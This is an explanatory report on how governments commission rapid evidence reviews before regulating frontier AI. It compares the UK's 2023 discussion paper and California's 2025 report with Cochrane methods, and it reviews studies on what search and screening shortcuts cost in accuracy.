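# Commissioned Rapid Evidence Reviews and AI Legislation

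## What a commissioned rapid evidence review is

A commissioned rapid evidence review is a summary of existing research that a government requests, setting both the question and the deadline. Reviewers finish it in weeks or months by shortening or skipping some of the steps of a full review, which takes a year or more. *Rapid Evidence Assessments* (Breckon, Oliver and colleagues, 2023), a guide for officials who commission these reviews, lists examples that UK public bodies have ordered on the airborne spread of Covid-19, microplastics in fresh water and programmes for perpetrators of domestic abuse. Since 2022, several governments have commissioned such reviews, or something similar, before deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence.

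The two most important cases come from the UK and California. In October 2023 the UK government issued a discussion paper on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In June 2025 a group of scholars gave Governor Gavin Newsom of California a report on how the state might govern such models. Neither document is called a rapid review, and whether they qualify as rapid reviews depends on what a full review involves.

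In a *systematic review*, reviewers follow a written protocol, search exhaustively, apply explicit rules about which studies to include, and check the quality of each one. A *rapid review* is a shorter version in which they drop or shorten some of these steps to meet a deadline, and they ought to disclose which. *Commissioned* means only that someone requested the review. A commissioned review can be systematic, rapid or neither.

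### The steps, and which of them a rapid review may shorten

The most detailed standard comes from the Cochrane Collaboration, an international producer of systematic reviews in health care. Its rapid review specialists issued interim guidance in *Cochrane Rapid Reviews Methods Group offers evidence-informed guidance to conduct rapid reviews* (2021), with 26 recommendations drawn from a survey of 63 respondents. Garritty, Hamel and colleagues (2024) set out the current 24 in *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews*. They limit a Cochrane rapid review to six months. They also warn that it is misleading to think of a rapid review as a systematic review done faster, because a team large enough to run every step in full and in parallel would still be doing a systematic review, however early it finished.

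A review starts with a question, which reviewers of interventions usually break into four parts, abbreviated PICO: the population, the intervention, the comparator and the outcome. *The Production of Quick Scoping Reviews and Rapid Evidence Assessments* (Collins, Coughlin and colleagues, 2015), a how-to guide with UK government funding, gives the example of pesticides on sports grounds and other amenity land. The population is the bodies of water, the intervention is the pesticide, the comparator is its absence, and the outcomes include water quality and human health. A rapid review team may narrow the question at this stage, and this is often the most effective cut it makes. Cochrane advises limiting the number of interventions and looking at no more than seven outcomes.

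The team then writes a protocol, fixing its search terms, inclusion rules and method of synthesis before it looks at the results. The team cannot skip this step, which Collins and colleagues say distinguishes a rapid evidence assessment from a looser literature review. The team may amend the protocol during the review if it records the changes.

A rapid review team has more freedom in the search itself. It can use only two bibliographic databases, set a date limit if it can justify one, and look only briefly at grey literature (work published outside academic journals). Garritty and colleagues acknowledge that grey literature matters more than the databases for some topics. AI is plausibly one of them, since much of its research appears as preprints and company documents.

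Screening follows: reviewers read titles and abstracts, throw out what is irrelevant, then do the same with the full texts. In a full review two people judge every record independently. Under the Cochrane guidance two people judge at least 20% of the records, and one person may finish alone if the pair agreed well enough, with a kappa of 0.8 or more. Kappa corrects raw agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

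Here $p_o$ is the share of records on which the two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts a record. Suppose that each accepts 20 of 200 abstracts and that they agree on 190. Raw agreement is 0.95 and chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72, and the two reviewers have to continue together. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when relevant studies are rare, which is one reason Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer‐Streit (2026), in the tutorial *Rapid Reviews*, advise reading it in context. No study supports the 20% figure either; it comes from the experience of the people who wrote the guidance.

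After screening, the team extracts the data. In a rapid review, one person can do this, taking only the fields relevant to the question, while a second checks the critical numbers.

Published standards differ on the quality check, which reviewers call risk-of-bias assessment. For each study, they ask, for example, whether the randomisation was sound. Garritty and colleagues discourage leaving this step out and permit only a lighter version, in which one person assesses the studies and another checks the assessments. In practice, teams often skip it. Breckon and colleagues cite a study of rapid reviews in which dropping the quality assessment was one of the three most common shortcuts, along with using a single reviewer and ignoring grey literature. Collins and colleagues call a review without this step a quick scoping review. They say it can inform the general direction of a policy, but a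 review that directly informs a decision should include the appraisal. This distinction is sensible but awkward for AI reports, whose readers may go on to vote on a bill.

Finally, the team synthesizes the results, at minimum in a narrative summary and optionally by pooling them statistically. If time allows, it also grades how certain each main finding is, using a scheme called GRADE. It then reports every shortcut it took and how that might have skewed the result. Teams can skip many of the recommendations and still call the product a rapid review, but readers need this disclosure to judge it.

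Cochrane's methodologists examined 128 rapid reviews and found that many authors had not followed certain recommendations, such as having a colleague check the search strategy, though some had screened more thoroughly than the guidance required. The guidance covers only the effectiveness of health interventions, and Cochrane has not yet adapted it to other kinds of question. A legislator may want to know what an AI model might do in two years, a question for which no trial exists.

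### Rapid evidence assessments in the UK government

British officials mostly use the term *rapid evidence assessment*. The Government Social Research Unit put a toolkit for these assessments online in 2008, according to WiredGov's *New Rapid Evidence Assessment Toolkit* (2008), and the guide by Collins and colleagues builds on later civil service advice. Collins and colleagues divide the labour strictly. A "user", the official who needs the answer, commissions the work and signs it off. A steering group of about five people, including someone with experience of evidence reviews, helps to define the question. A separate review team writes the protocol, searches for evidence and reports. At an inception meeting, they all agree on one primary question, preferably a closed one, and at most two secondary questions.

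Estimates of how long a rapid evidence review takes vary. Collins and colleagues allow five to eight months and roughly £20,000–50,000 for a rapid evidence assessment, compared with 10 to 18 months and roughly £80,000–120,000 for a systematic review. Breckon and colleagues give three to six months as a rule of thumb, and the UK Health Security Agency's *Rapid reviews* (2025) gives two to four. The Department for Business and Trade's *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the department found even these assessments slow and expensive enough to delay policy work.

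### Why legislatures cannot wait

Breckon and colleagues cite an estimate that a systematic review takes 15 months on average. Legislatures do not set their calendars to allow for this. Newsom asked for his report in September 2024, so a 15-month review would have reached him around December 2025, some three months after California's legislators had finished voting on that year's bills. The British government had a diplomatic deadline. It published its paper a week before it hosted the AI Safety Summit, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) dates to 1 and 2 November 2023.

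AI also changes while a review is under way. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and o3 among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. A 15-month review begun that month would have come out in June 2026, when all three developers had already released newer models.

*Trading certainty for speed* (2017), an international survey, found that decision-makers accepted some loss of validity in return for a quick answer but still expected a rapid review to come close to a systematic one. How close it comes depends on the shortcuts taken, and methodologists have measured the effects of several.

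### Advocacy papers, consultations and standing panels

An advocacy paper can look much like a review, with the same footnotes and executive summary, but the two differ in who chose the question and whether the answer was open. An advocate may cite whatever supports the case. Breckon and colleagues illustrate the danger with deworming tablets for schoolchildren. After a landmark 2004 study found gains in health and schooling, many governments and donors promoted mass treatment, but a 2017 systematic review of 52 studies found little or no average effect on attendance or achievement.

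By this test, the British paper is a doubtful example of a rapid evidence review. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) states in its subtitle that AI risk needs more research. In the introduction to the web edition, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, officials state the government's belief that more research is needed, promise to explain why, and add that they focus on evidence for risks. They are open about this and mention experts who think some of the risks are overstated, but a review team following the neutral framing that Breckon and colleagues want would not have put the conclusion in the subtitle. Bommasani and colleagues were more careful about framing, and argue neither for nor against any particular bill.

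A public consultation collects the views of whoever chooses to reply. The replies help a government learn who objects and why, but they are not a sample of the research. Consultation can be one stage of a review, as in California, where the working group invited comments on its draft.

A standing scientific panel outlasts any single question and reports again as the evidence changes, whereas the team behind a commissioned review reports once and disbands. Both rely on experts, and Breckon and colleagues are wary of this because experts can be overconfident, favour evidence that fits their prior beliefs and have agendas. A systematic method is partly meant to guard against these problems. Breckon and colleagues concede that where good research hardly exists, expert judgement may be the only material available, in which case the team should elicit it in a structured way.

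### The cases

This report considers four other documents alongside the British and Californian ones. Australia's government obtained a short report on generative AI from academics in early 2023, the only one of the six with "rapid" in its title. Brazil's Senate appointed a commission of jurists in 2022, which went beyond a review and drafted a bill. The US Commerce Department reported in July 2024 on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The International AI Safety Report, which many governments back jointly, serves as a comparison because its repeated editions make it closer to a standing panel.

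| Case | Commissioner | Authors | Time taken | Product | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | UK government | Science and technology department (DSIT); Government Office for Science for one annex | Annex research April–September 2023; publication 25 October | Discussion paper with annexes | AI Safety Summit, 1–2 November 2023 |
| California, 2025 | Governor Newsom | Three co-leads, with scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment | About nine months; draft after six | Report with eight principles | SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, September 2025 |
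| Australia, 2023 | National Science and Technology Council, for the science minister | Academics, through the learned academies | Weeks | Short information report | Government consultation on AI rules, June 2023 |
| Brazil, 2022 | President of the Senate | Commission of 18 jurists | About nine months | Report and draft bill | Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 |
| US Commerce Department, 2024 | President Biden, by executive order | The department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) | Nine months | Report on open-weight models | Advice to monitor, with no restrictions for the time being; order since rescinded |
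| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 summit | About 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio | About 14 months to the first full edition, January 2025 | Recurring scientific report | Further editions; a source for the California report |

The British and Californian documents count as rapid reviews because of their function, which was to give a government a digestible summary of existing research sooner than a systematic review could. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), officials of the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) thank over 50 experts for contributions made "often with unreasonable deadlines".

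The case is much weaker on method. Neither team published a protocol, a list of databases or a quality rating for each study it used. Garritty and colleagues count a document as a systematic review if it has clear inclusion or exclusion criteria, searches at least two databases, assesses risk of bias, and lists and synthesises the included studies. Both AI documents would fail this test. They would not qualify as rapid evidence assessments either, because they lack a protocol. The closest match in the typology of Breckon and colleagues is the "rapid literature review", which takes anything from days to months. Definitions in this field are loose, and *Paper 2: Performing rapid reviews* (2022), by researchers from the Cochrane group, concedes that no universally accepted one exists, but every version of the standard requires reviewers to say what they left out.

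The same body can also hold more than one role. The UK government both commissioned and published the London paper, and outside reviewers, including Bengio, "only provided comments for consideration", according to its acknowledgements. Independent scholars wrote the California report.

Bommasani and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that the science of evaluating AI is too immature to rank some kinds of evidence above others, as medicine can with randomised trials. They therefore read "evidence" broadly and include simulations and the histories of the internet, consumer products and energy policy. This is a reasonable argument about what to include, but a weaker reason to do without a protocol, since a team can write down in advance how it will choose historical cases just as it would for trials. Haste does not entirely explain the gap either. The California group took nine months,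 which is longer than Cochrane allows for a rapid review and about as long as the quickest systematic reviews in the estimate by Collins and colleagues.

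## How the commission sets the question and the deadline

Collins and colleagues recommend starting with an agreed question, but neither the Californian nor the British paper did. Governor Newsom announced his request in a press release on the day he vetoed an AI bill, and his experts then worked out for themselves what it covered. British officials took their subject from a summit's agenda. These early choices determined much of what each paper could conclude.

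### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. Bustamante reports for the European Audiovisual Observatory that the Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1 and that Wiener amended it substantially in August on advice from industry. The Assembly then approved it by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9.

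According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive adaptations of those models. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

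Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted developers to adopt safety protocols. He objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that its thresholds of cost and computing power would cover only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The bill also applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but it most naturally means measuring how fast models have been improving and forecasting their progress. In a statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the senator replied that leading AI experts had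 helped to craft the bill and rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis.

The governor had already published an opinion on one of the main questions his experts would face, whether a law should pick out models by cost and compute. Nine months later Bommasani and colleagues advised against using training compute alone, much as he had. They may not have been deferring to him, since one of the works they cite on the weakness of compute as a measure of risk is by Bommasani and dates from 2023, before the veto. They also think compute may be the best of the cost-based measures and could serve as an easy first filter, which is a more favorable view of SB 1047's approach than the veto message gave. (They describe the bill's threshold as $100 million in training costs, although developers also had to exceed the compute figure to be covered.) The choice of authors may have mattered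 as much as the wording of the request.

### One sentence from the governor

The Office of the Governor of California made the request on the day of the veto, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). The announcement named three experts: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the computing college at Berkeley. The core request, a single sentence, was for them to help California develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI, focusing on a trajectory analysis of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks.

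That sentence combines policy advice, in designing guardrails, with forecasting, in the trajectory analysis, and someone could do either well without doing the other. It also doesn't contain a question that a rapid review team could search on. Following Collins and colleagues, such a team might have asked whether compulsory safety disclosure leads to fewer serious AI incidents than voluntary disclosure does. That question has all four PICO parts, but in 2024 hardly any studies would have addressed it. The request was therefore loose partly as a sensible response to thin evidence, though this also left the authors a great deal to decide.

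The emphasis shifted from AI's trajectory to its governance as the work went on. In their *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (11 December 2024), the three leaders of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models still described their job as helping the state to assess capabilities and "potential trajectories", and promised a review of recent literature. By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described the request as being for a report to help California develop an effective approach to the deployment, use and governance of generative AI. Their main chapters cover historical cases, transparency, adverse event reporting and thresholds. They discuss the trajectory in part of the introduction, where they trace how models had improved since the veto and cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that experts disagree on whether progress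 will be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Newsom had vetoed one bill for lack of a trajectory analysis, but a year later he signed another even though his own experts had found no agreement about the trajectory.

### What the Californian authors left out

Bommasani and colleagues say they do not cover the effects of AI on labour and the future of work, the environmental effects of large data centres, or the full range of ways people can misuse AI. They say they based these limits on their understanding of the governor's request.

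The justification holds up fairly well for labour. In the same announcement, the Office of the Governor of California promised a separate effort in which academics would bring together labour groups and private companies to discuss generative AI in the workplace. It also assigned the state's emergency services office to assess risks to energy, water and communications infrastructure. The announcement contains no such project for data centres. The final report lists labour disruption and environmental damage as systemic risks but offers no principles for dealing with either. The report also cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that found concern about jobs and the economy, so its authors knew that the public cared about at least one of the missing subjects.

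A less obvious gap is how AI is used. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for regulating large models without regard to where people deploy them, but he then commissioned a study of frontier models, which are generally large. Many people who commented on the draft wanted more on particular applications and settings. The report treated these as out of scope, even though the request was close to the governor's complaint. It addressed them only in part, by suggesting that a threshold could depend on how many people use a model or on whether it helps decide who gets a job or a home.

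The authors' neutrality on particular bills kept them out of the quarrel over SB 1047, but it also meant that legislators got no verdict on whether that bill would have worked. Nor could it stop the commissioner or a bill's sponsor from using the report to support their own positions. The Office of the Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), published the same day as the report, presented it as a reply to a federal spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, a press release from that September, acknowledged that the report endorsed no specific legislation but described his new bill, SB 53, as enacting its recommendations.

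Readers of the draft noticed that the assignment was vague. Bommasani and colleagues report that comments among the more than 60 responses often expressed uncertainty about the scope, the purpose or the group's remit. They reply that the scope followed from the group's "interpretation of the request". If the governor's office and the group had published an agreed protocol in the autumn of 2024, with the question and a list of exclusions, critics could have challenged the exclusions while there was still time to change them.

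### The summit's definition of frontier AI

The British government was more precise about its subject. On 25 September 2023 it published *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting that covered its scope and the term "frontier AI". *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper that followed, defines the term "for the purposes of the Summit" as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. GO-Science calls this "the government's chosen definition" in its annex.

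The definition excludes narrow systems, however powerful. Officials name AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and DALL·E 3, which makes pictures. The definition would also exclude a specialised model for designing biological molecules, although Newsom worried about that sort of smaller system a year later. The authors applied the limit inconsistently, using images that DALL·E 3's predecessor, DALL-E 2, could produce by 2022 to show how fast AI has progressed. GO-Science had trouble with the definition as well. At one point its officials write that future systems will need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", but the most advanced models of the day must already meet it, since the definition uses their capabilities as its threshold.

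The discussion paper's conclusion that AI risk needs more research was just as fixed. Strong evidence of danger would have supported it, but so would weak or conflicting evidence, because uncertainty is also a reason to do research. Only a finding that scientists already understood the risks well could have counted against it, and nobody expected that in 2023. Evidence could have supported either answer to a question such as whether developers should need a licence to train a frontier model. UK government officials call the paper "by no means conclusive" and present it as the start of a conversation. That is reasonable for a summit background paper, but a parliament deciding whether to legislate would need to learn more than that the subject deserves attention.

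GO-Science officials had longer to prepare their annex, although the more than 50 experts who contributed faced tight deadlines. The officials worked on it from April to September 2023, so they had done most of the work before the government published its introduction to the summit. The annex deals with future risks and leaves present ones, such as disinformation, largely to other publications. The officials concede that it would benefit from more behavioural and social science and from attention to side effects such as energy use. They also record that many of the experts "were at pains" to point out the benefits of AI, which were not the paper's focus. The experts evidently found the question one-sided, but the officials kept to it.

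### The calendars

Newsom gave no delivery date in his announcement, saying only that he would continue to work with the Legislature on the matter "during its next session". The group set its own dates in the December update, promising a draft in the first quarter of 2025 and a final report by the summer. It met both, publishing the draft on 18 March (Office of the Governor of California, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader*, 2025) and the final version on 17 June. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced the signing that day.

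| Event in California | Date | Days since the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 and request to the experts | 29 September 2024 | 0 |
| Group's first public plan | 11 December 2024 | 73 |
| Draft report | 18 March 2025 | 170 |
| Deadline for comments | 8 April 2025 | 191 |
| Final report | 17 June 2025 | 261 |
| Newsom signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 365 |

The final report came out 104 days before the bill was signed, which gave legislators enough time to use it. For a hearing on 16 July, 29 days after the report's publication, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote an analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that proposed amendments to bring the bill closer to the report.

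The British intervals were much shorter. The discussion paper came out 30 days after the introduction to the summit and seven days before the summit. GO-Science invited readers to challenge its conclusions, but delegates had only a week to read the annex and dispute it. In California, outsiders had 21 days to comment on the draft, and the authors had another 70 days to revise it.

### When more time is worth taking

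Whether a review team should ask for an extension depends on four quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that the extra work changes the conclusion, $L$ the loss that lawmakers avoid if it does, $q$ the chance that the extension makes the review miss the legislative session, and $V$ the value of being on time. More time is worth taking only if

$$p \times L > q \times V$$

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has a finished report in mid-June and is deciding whether to spend three more months on it. The legislative session is due to end in September. The evidence is fairly settled, so there is a 10% chance that more work would change the conclusion. Acting on a wrong conclusion would cost the state $200 million, so the expected gain from waiting is $20 million. Waiting would also create a 90% chance of missing the session, and a law this year is worth $50 million more than a law next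 year, so the expected cost of waiting is $45 million. The team should therefore publish, unless it puts the chance of changing its conclusion above 22.5% (45/200).

Now suppose the team is considering the same three months in December, when its draft is thin and the whole session is still ahead. More work has a 30% chance of changing the conclusion and only a 10% chance of making the team miss the session. The expected gain is $60 million and the expected cost is $5 million, so the team should take the time.

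Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but researchers and the commissioner can each estimate some of them. Researchers can judge how likely their conclusion is to change. The commissioner knows the calendar and has a better idea of how much harm a year's delay would do, which depends on whether the same bill could pass next year. If either side sets the deadline alone, it is likely to ignore half of the calculation. For the British paper, $q$ was practically 1 for any delay of more than a week because the summit date was fixed, though the government would have lost a briefing for delegates rather than a law if the paper had been late.

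Publishing a draft also lowers $V$, the loss from being late, which makes it easier to justify spending longer on the final version. Legislators in California had a usable version of the report from day 170, so if the final version had missed the session, they would have lost only the revisions.

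## Shortcuts in searching and selecting studies, and what they cost

A review team that takes a shortcut doesn't know which studies it has missed. Methodologists estimate the loss by taking a finished systematic review, treating its list of studies as complete, and checking what share of those studies a quicker method would have found. They call this share *recall*, or sensitivity. Some also check whether the review's conclusion would have changed, since a team can miss several small studies and still get the right answer.

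*Trading certainty for speed* surveyed 325 guideline developers and health decision-makers in 2016. They were asked to imagine an 18-month systematic review that was certain to be right and a rapid review that took three months. The median respondent would accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer from the rapid review, or 6.5% when the question concerned preventive drugs. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 50%. A legislator might tolerate more or less risk, but 10% is a reasonable yardstick.

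### Fewer databases

A team that searches one database instead of several writes a single search strategy, has no duplicates to remove and reads fewer abstracts. To find out what such shortcuts miss, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018), in *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, repeated the search for each of 60 randomly chosen Cochrane reviews of clinical treatments in 14 shortened forms. Where a search missed studies, they recalculated the results without those studies and asked the review's authors whether they would still draw the same conclusion.

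Searching only Embase, a large medical database, changed the conclusion in 27% of the reviews, counting a loss of certainty as a change. Searching three databases and reference lists changed it in 8%. That is below the 10% limit the researchers had set in advance, but with only 60 reviews the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%, so they could not conclude that even this search was as good as a full one. Combining one database with another, or with reference lists, would have led to the opposite conclusion in only about 2% of reviews. A moderately shortened search is therefore more likely to leave reviewers unsure of a true finding than to give them a false one.

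Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, tested shortcuts on a larger scale, but by simulation. They took 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies into one estimate. They then removed the studies that a given shortcut would have missed and recalculated the odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with and without a treatment.

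| Shortcut | Studies kept | Meta-analyses whose result moved by less than 5% | Meta-analyses left with no studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed only | 88.6% | 81.0% | 3.7% |
| Last 20 years only | 77.1% | 70.8% | 10.5% |
| Last 10 years only | 46.2% | 38.9% | 29.2% |
| Last 5 years only | 24.9% | 19.1% | 48.2% |
| No trials with fewer than 50 people | 77.3% | 68.4% | 9.6% |
| No trials with fewer than 200 people | 30.4% | 28.4% | 44.7% |
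| Largest trial only | 15.6% | 34.0% | 0% |

Restricting the search to PubMed, a free database of medical literature, affected the results least. In about 10% of the meta-analyses, the result changed by 20% or more or was lost, which is at the limit of what the survey respondents would accept. The simulation somewhat understates the effect of this shortcut, because Marshall and colleagues counted a study as found if PubMed indexed it at all, whereas a real search would also miss some indexed studies. The results changed easily partly because the median meta-analysis contained only four studies. The researchers found no sign that any of the shortcuts shifted the estimates consistently in one direction.

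Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2020) reported in *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches* that short and full searches led to identical or very similar estimates. But in 6–13% of the meta-analyses, depending on the search, the effect reversed or could no longer be estimated.

### Date and language limits

A date limit is easy to apply and removes a lot of reading, but in medicine the reading saved doesn't justify the evidence lost, because old trials of a drug are still informative. In the simulation, a five-year limit left almost half of the meta-analyses with no studies to pool.

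The effect of a date limit on an AI review would depend on the question. A search in October 2023 with a five-year limit would have kept nearly everything on large language models, which hardly existed before 2018, but removed much of the historical material that Bommasani and colleagues used. A team with both recent and historical questions needs a separate limit for each.

Limiting a review by language avoids translation and usually changes the results little, but it can change them substantially or remove all the data. *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, a study of reviews relevant to children, reports the effect of removing non-English studies from 15 meta-analyses. The change was negligible or small in nine, moderate in two and large in two. The other two lost all their data, including one on Chinese medicinal herbs for influenza. *Language bias in orthodontic systematic reviews*,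 a smaller comparison of 14 dental meta-analyses, found that non-English studies tended to report larger effects, but the difference could have been due to chance.

So the risk is low on average but very high where another country does much of the research. The frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues name include some from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. A team that reads only English can learn about these models from what the companies and their outside testers publish in English, but it would miss any untranslated Chinese-language safety research or government guidance.

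### One screener instead of two

Having one person screen the abstracts instead of two cuts screening time by about 60%, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) gives the most precise estimate of the share of relevant studies that a single screener misses. The researchers recruited 280 volunteers through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform, trained them briefly and gave each 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. The volunteers made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract, and the researchers compared these with two published systematic reviews.

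In a randomised trial, single screeners kept 86.6% of the relevant studies (95% confidence interval 80.6–91.2%), while pairs kept 97.5% (95.1–98.8%). According to the researchers' conference poster, *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*, they randomised volunteers to a topic and then calculated the accuracy of single and dual screening from the pool of decisions. The trial therefore did not randomly assign volunteers to screen alone or in a pair.

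Pairs miss about as many relevant studies as simple probability would predict. If a pair keeps every abstract that either member accepts, and the two make mistakes independently, they should miss 0.134 × 0.134, or 1.8%, of the relevant studies. The measured loss was 2.5%, perhaps because a few abstracts mislead both readers.

A pair also lets through more irrelevant abstracts. Out of 1,000 abstracts, a single screener would send about 208 on to full-text reading and a pair about 313. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* cites estimates of 0.9 minutes to screen an abstract and seven minutes to screen a full text. At those speeds, the second person adds 15 hours of abstract reading, and the 105 additional full texts take one reader another 12 hours. This is a modest amount of extra work to find most of the missing studies, though it grows with the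 size of the search.

Experienced reviewers may do better than volunteers. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, 2019) collected four earlier evaluations covering 23 single screenings. The median screener missed 5% of the relevant studies, but the range was 0 to 58%. Waffenschmidt concluded that single screening could suit a rapid review if the screener was experienced.

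The effect of single screening on conclusions is less certain. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* mentions two earlier tests. In one, single screening made no difference to the conclusions, but in the other it changed them substantially in three of six screenings.

A team can also save time by using more people. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, volunteers screened the records for four urgent reviews, three of them within 48 hours, and wrongly rejected four of 109 eligible studies. A crowd screening for *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a harder topic, did less well. After training on just five practice records, it found 109 of 123 eligible studies (89%).

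### How the losses compound

Each measurement so far isolates one shortcut, but a rapid review team usually takes several. If a search finds a share $r_1$ of the relevant studies and screening keeps a share $r_2$ of those, the overall recall is

$$R = r_1 \times r_2$$

If the search finds 90% of the relevant studies, a team with one screener ends up with 78% of the relevant studies (0.90 × 0.866, using the trial's figure for a single screener). With two screeners, it ends up with 88% (0.90 × 0.975). Out of 50 relevant studies, the team would miss 11 with one screener and six with two.

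The formula treats the studies that the search finds as no harder to recognise than any others, but real losses can be worse. In *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues (2020) tested both shortcuts together on three ongoing Cochrane reviews. For each topic, three people each worked alone on the results of the same short search, producing nine rapid reviews in total.

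| Topic | Studies in the full review | Found by the short database search | In the three rapid reviews | Abstracts read: rapid / full | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug for Hodgkin's lymphoma | 3 | 3 | 3, 3 and 3 | About 100 / 675 | Same |
| Early hormone treatment for prostate cancer | 10 | 9 | 4, 5 and 6 | About 200 / 19,380 | Same, but less certain |
| Unconditional cash transfers to reduce poverty | 21 | 7 | 8, 9 and 10 | About 400 / 30,453 | Same in one review; too little evidence in two |

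For prostate cancer, the reviewers read only about 1% of the abstracts that the Cochrane team read. The search found nine of the ten studies, so the formula predicts that about eight would survive screening, but only four to six did. One reason may be that each screener also judged the full texts alone, and so had a second chance to exclude a relevant study.

The result for cash transfers is the most relevant to legislation because it is the only policy question of the three. The search found a third of the studies, and the reviewers found three or four more in reference lists. The studies that the search missed were all either grey literature or articles in journals that PubMed did not index. Affengruber and colleagues consider the approach feasible for focused clinical questions but not sensitive enough for complex public health topics. Nine reviews are too few to give a reliable average,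 but their results are a reason not to assume that 78% is typical.

### References from experts

Asking experts for references instead of running a search saves the work of searching and most of the screening. It is also a sensible way to find unpublished work. But the team no longer knows what share of the literature it has, because experts tend to know the work of their own circle and nobody has recorded what their lists leave out.

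Affengruber and colleagues tested part of this approach by starting their short search with references from experts. They asked each Cochrane review's authors for at least three important publications, then used PubMed's "similar articles" function to find more. For cash transfers, the experts' starting set covered only two of the 21 studies in the full review. This understates what the experts knew, since the researchers asked for only a few examples. But even after adding a database search and reference lists, they found fewer than half of the studies.

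### Unchecked data and unappraised studies

*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* cites an estimate that data extraction takes each reviewer 53 minutes per study, so a team with 40 studies saves about 35 hours if nobody repeats the work. Skipping the repeat risks a different sort of error from those of a short search, because the study stays in the review with the wrong number attached and readers have no reason to suspect it. Having a second person check only the figures behind the main conclusions, as the Cochrane guidance allows, takes a small part of those 35 hours. *Paper 2* warns that few empirical data guide reviewers' choices among shortcuts in general.

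Skipping the quality appraisal saves reading time, but it changes what the finished review means more than any other shortcut. A team that loses 10% of the studies at random still has a fair sample, but one that counts a biased study equally with a sound one may report the bias as a finding. The reassuring results on short searches don't justify skipping appraisal, because Marshall and colleagues started from studies that Cochrane's reviewers had already selected and, for the most part, appraised. Specialists in diagnostic tests consulted for *How to develop rapid reviews of diagnostic tests according to experts* agreed that a team should appraise quality however little time it had, but disagreed about whether a rapid review also needs a GRADE rating of certainty. Their view on appraisal is professional opinion rather than a measurement, but the reasoning is sound.

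### Language models as reviewers

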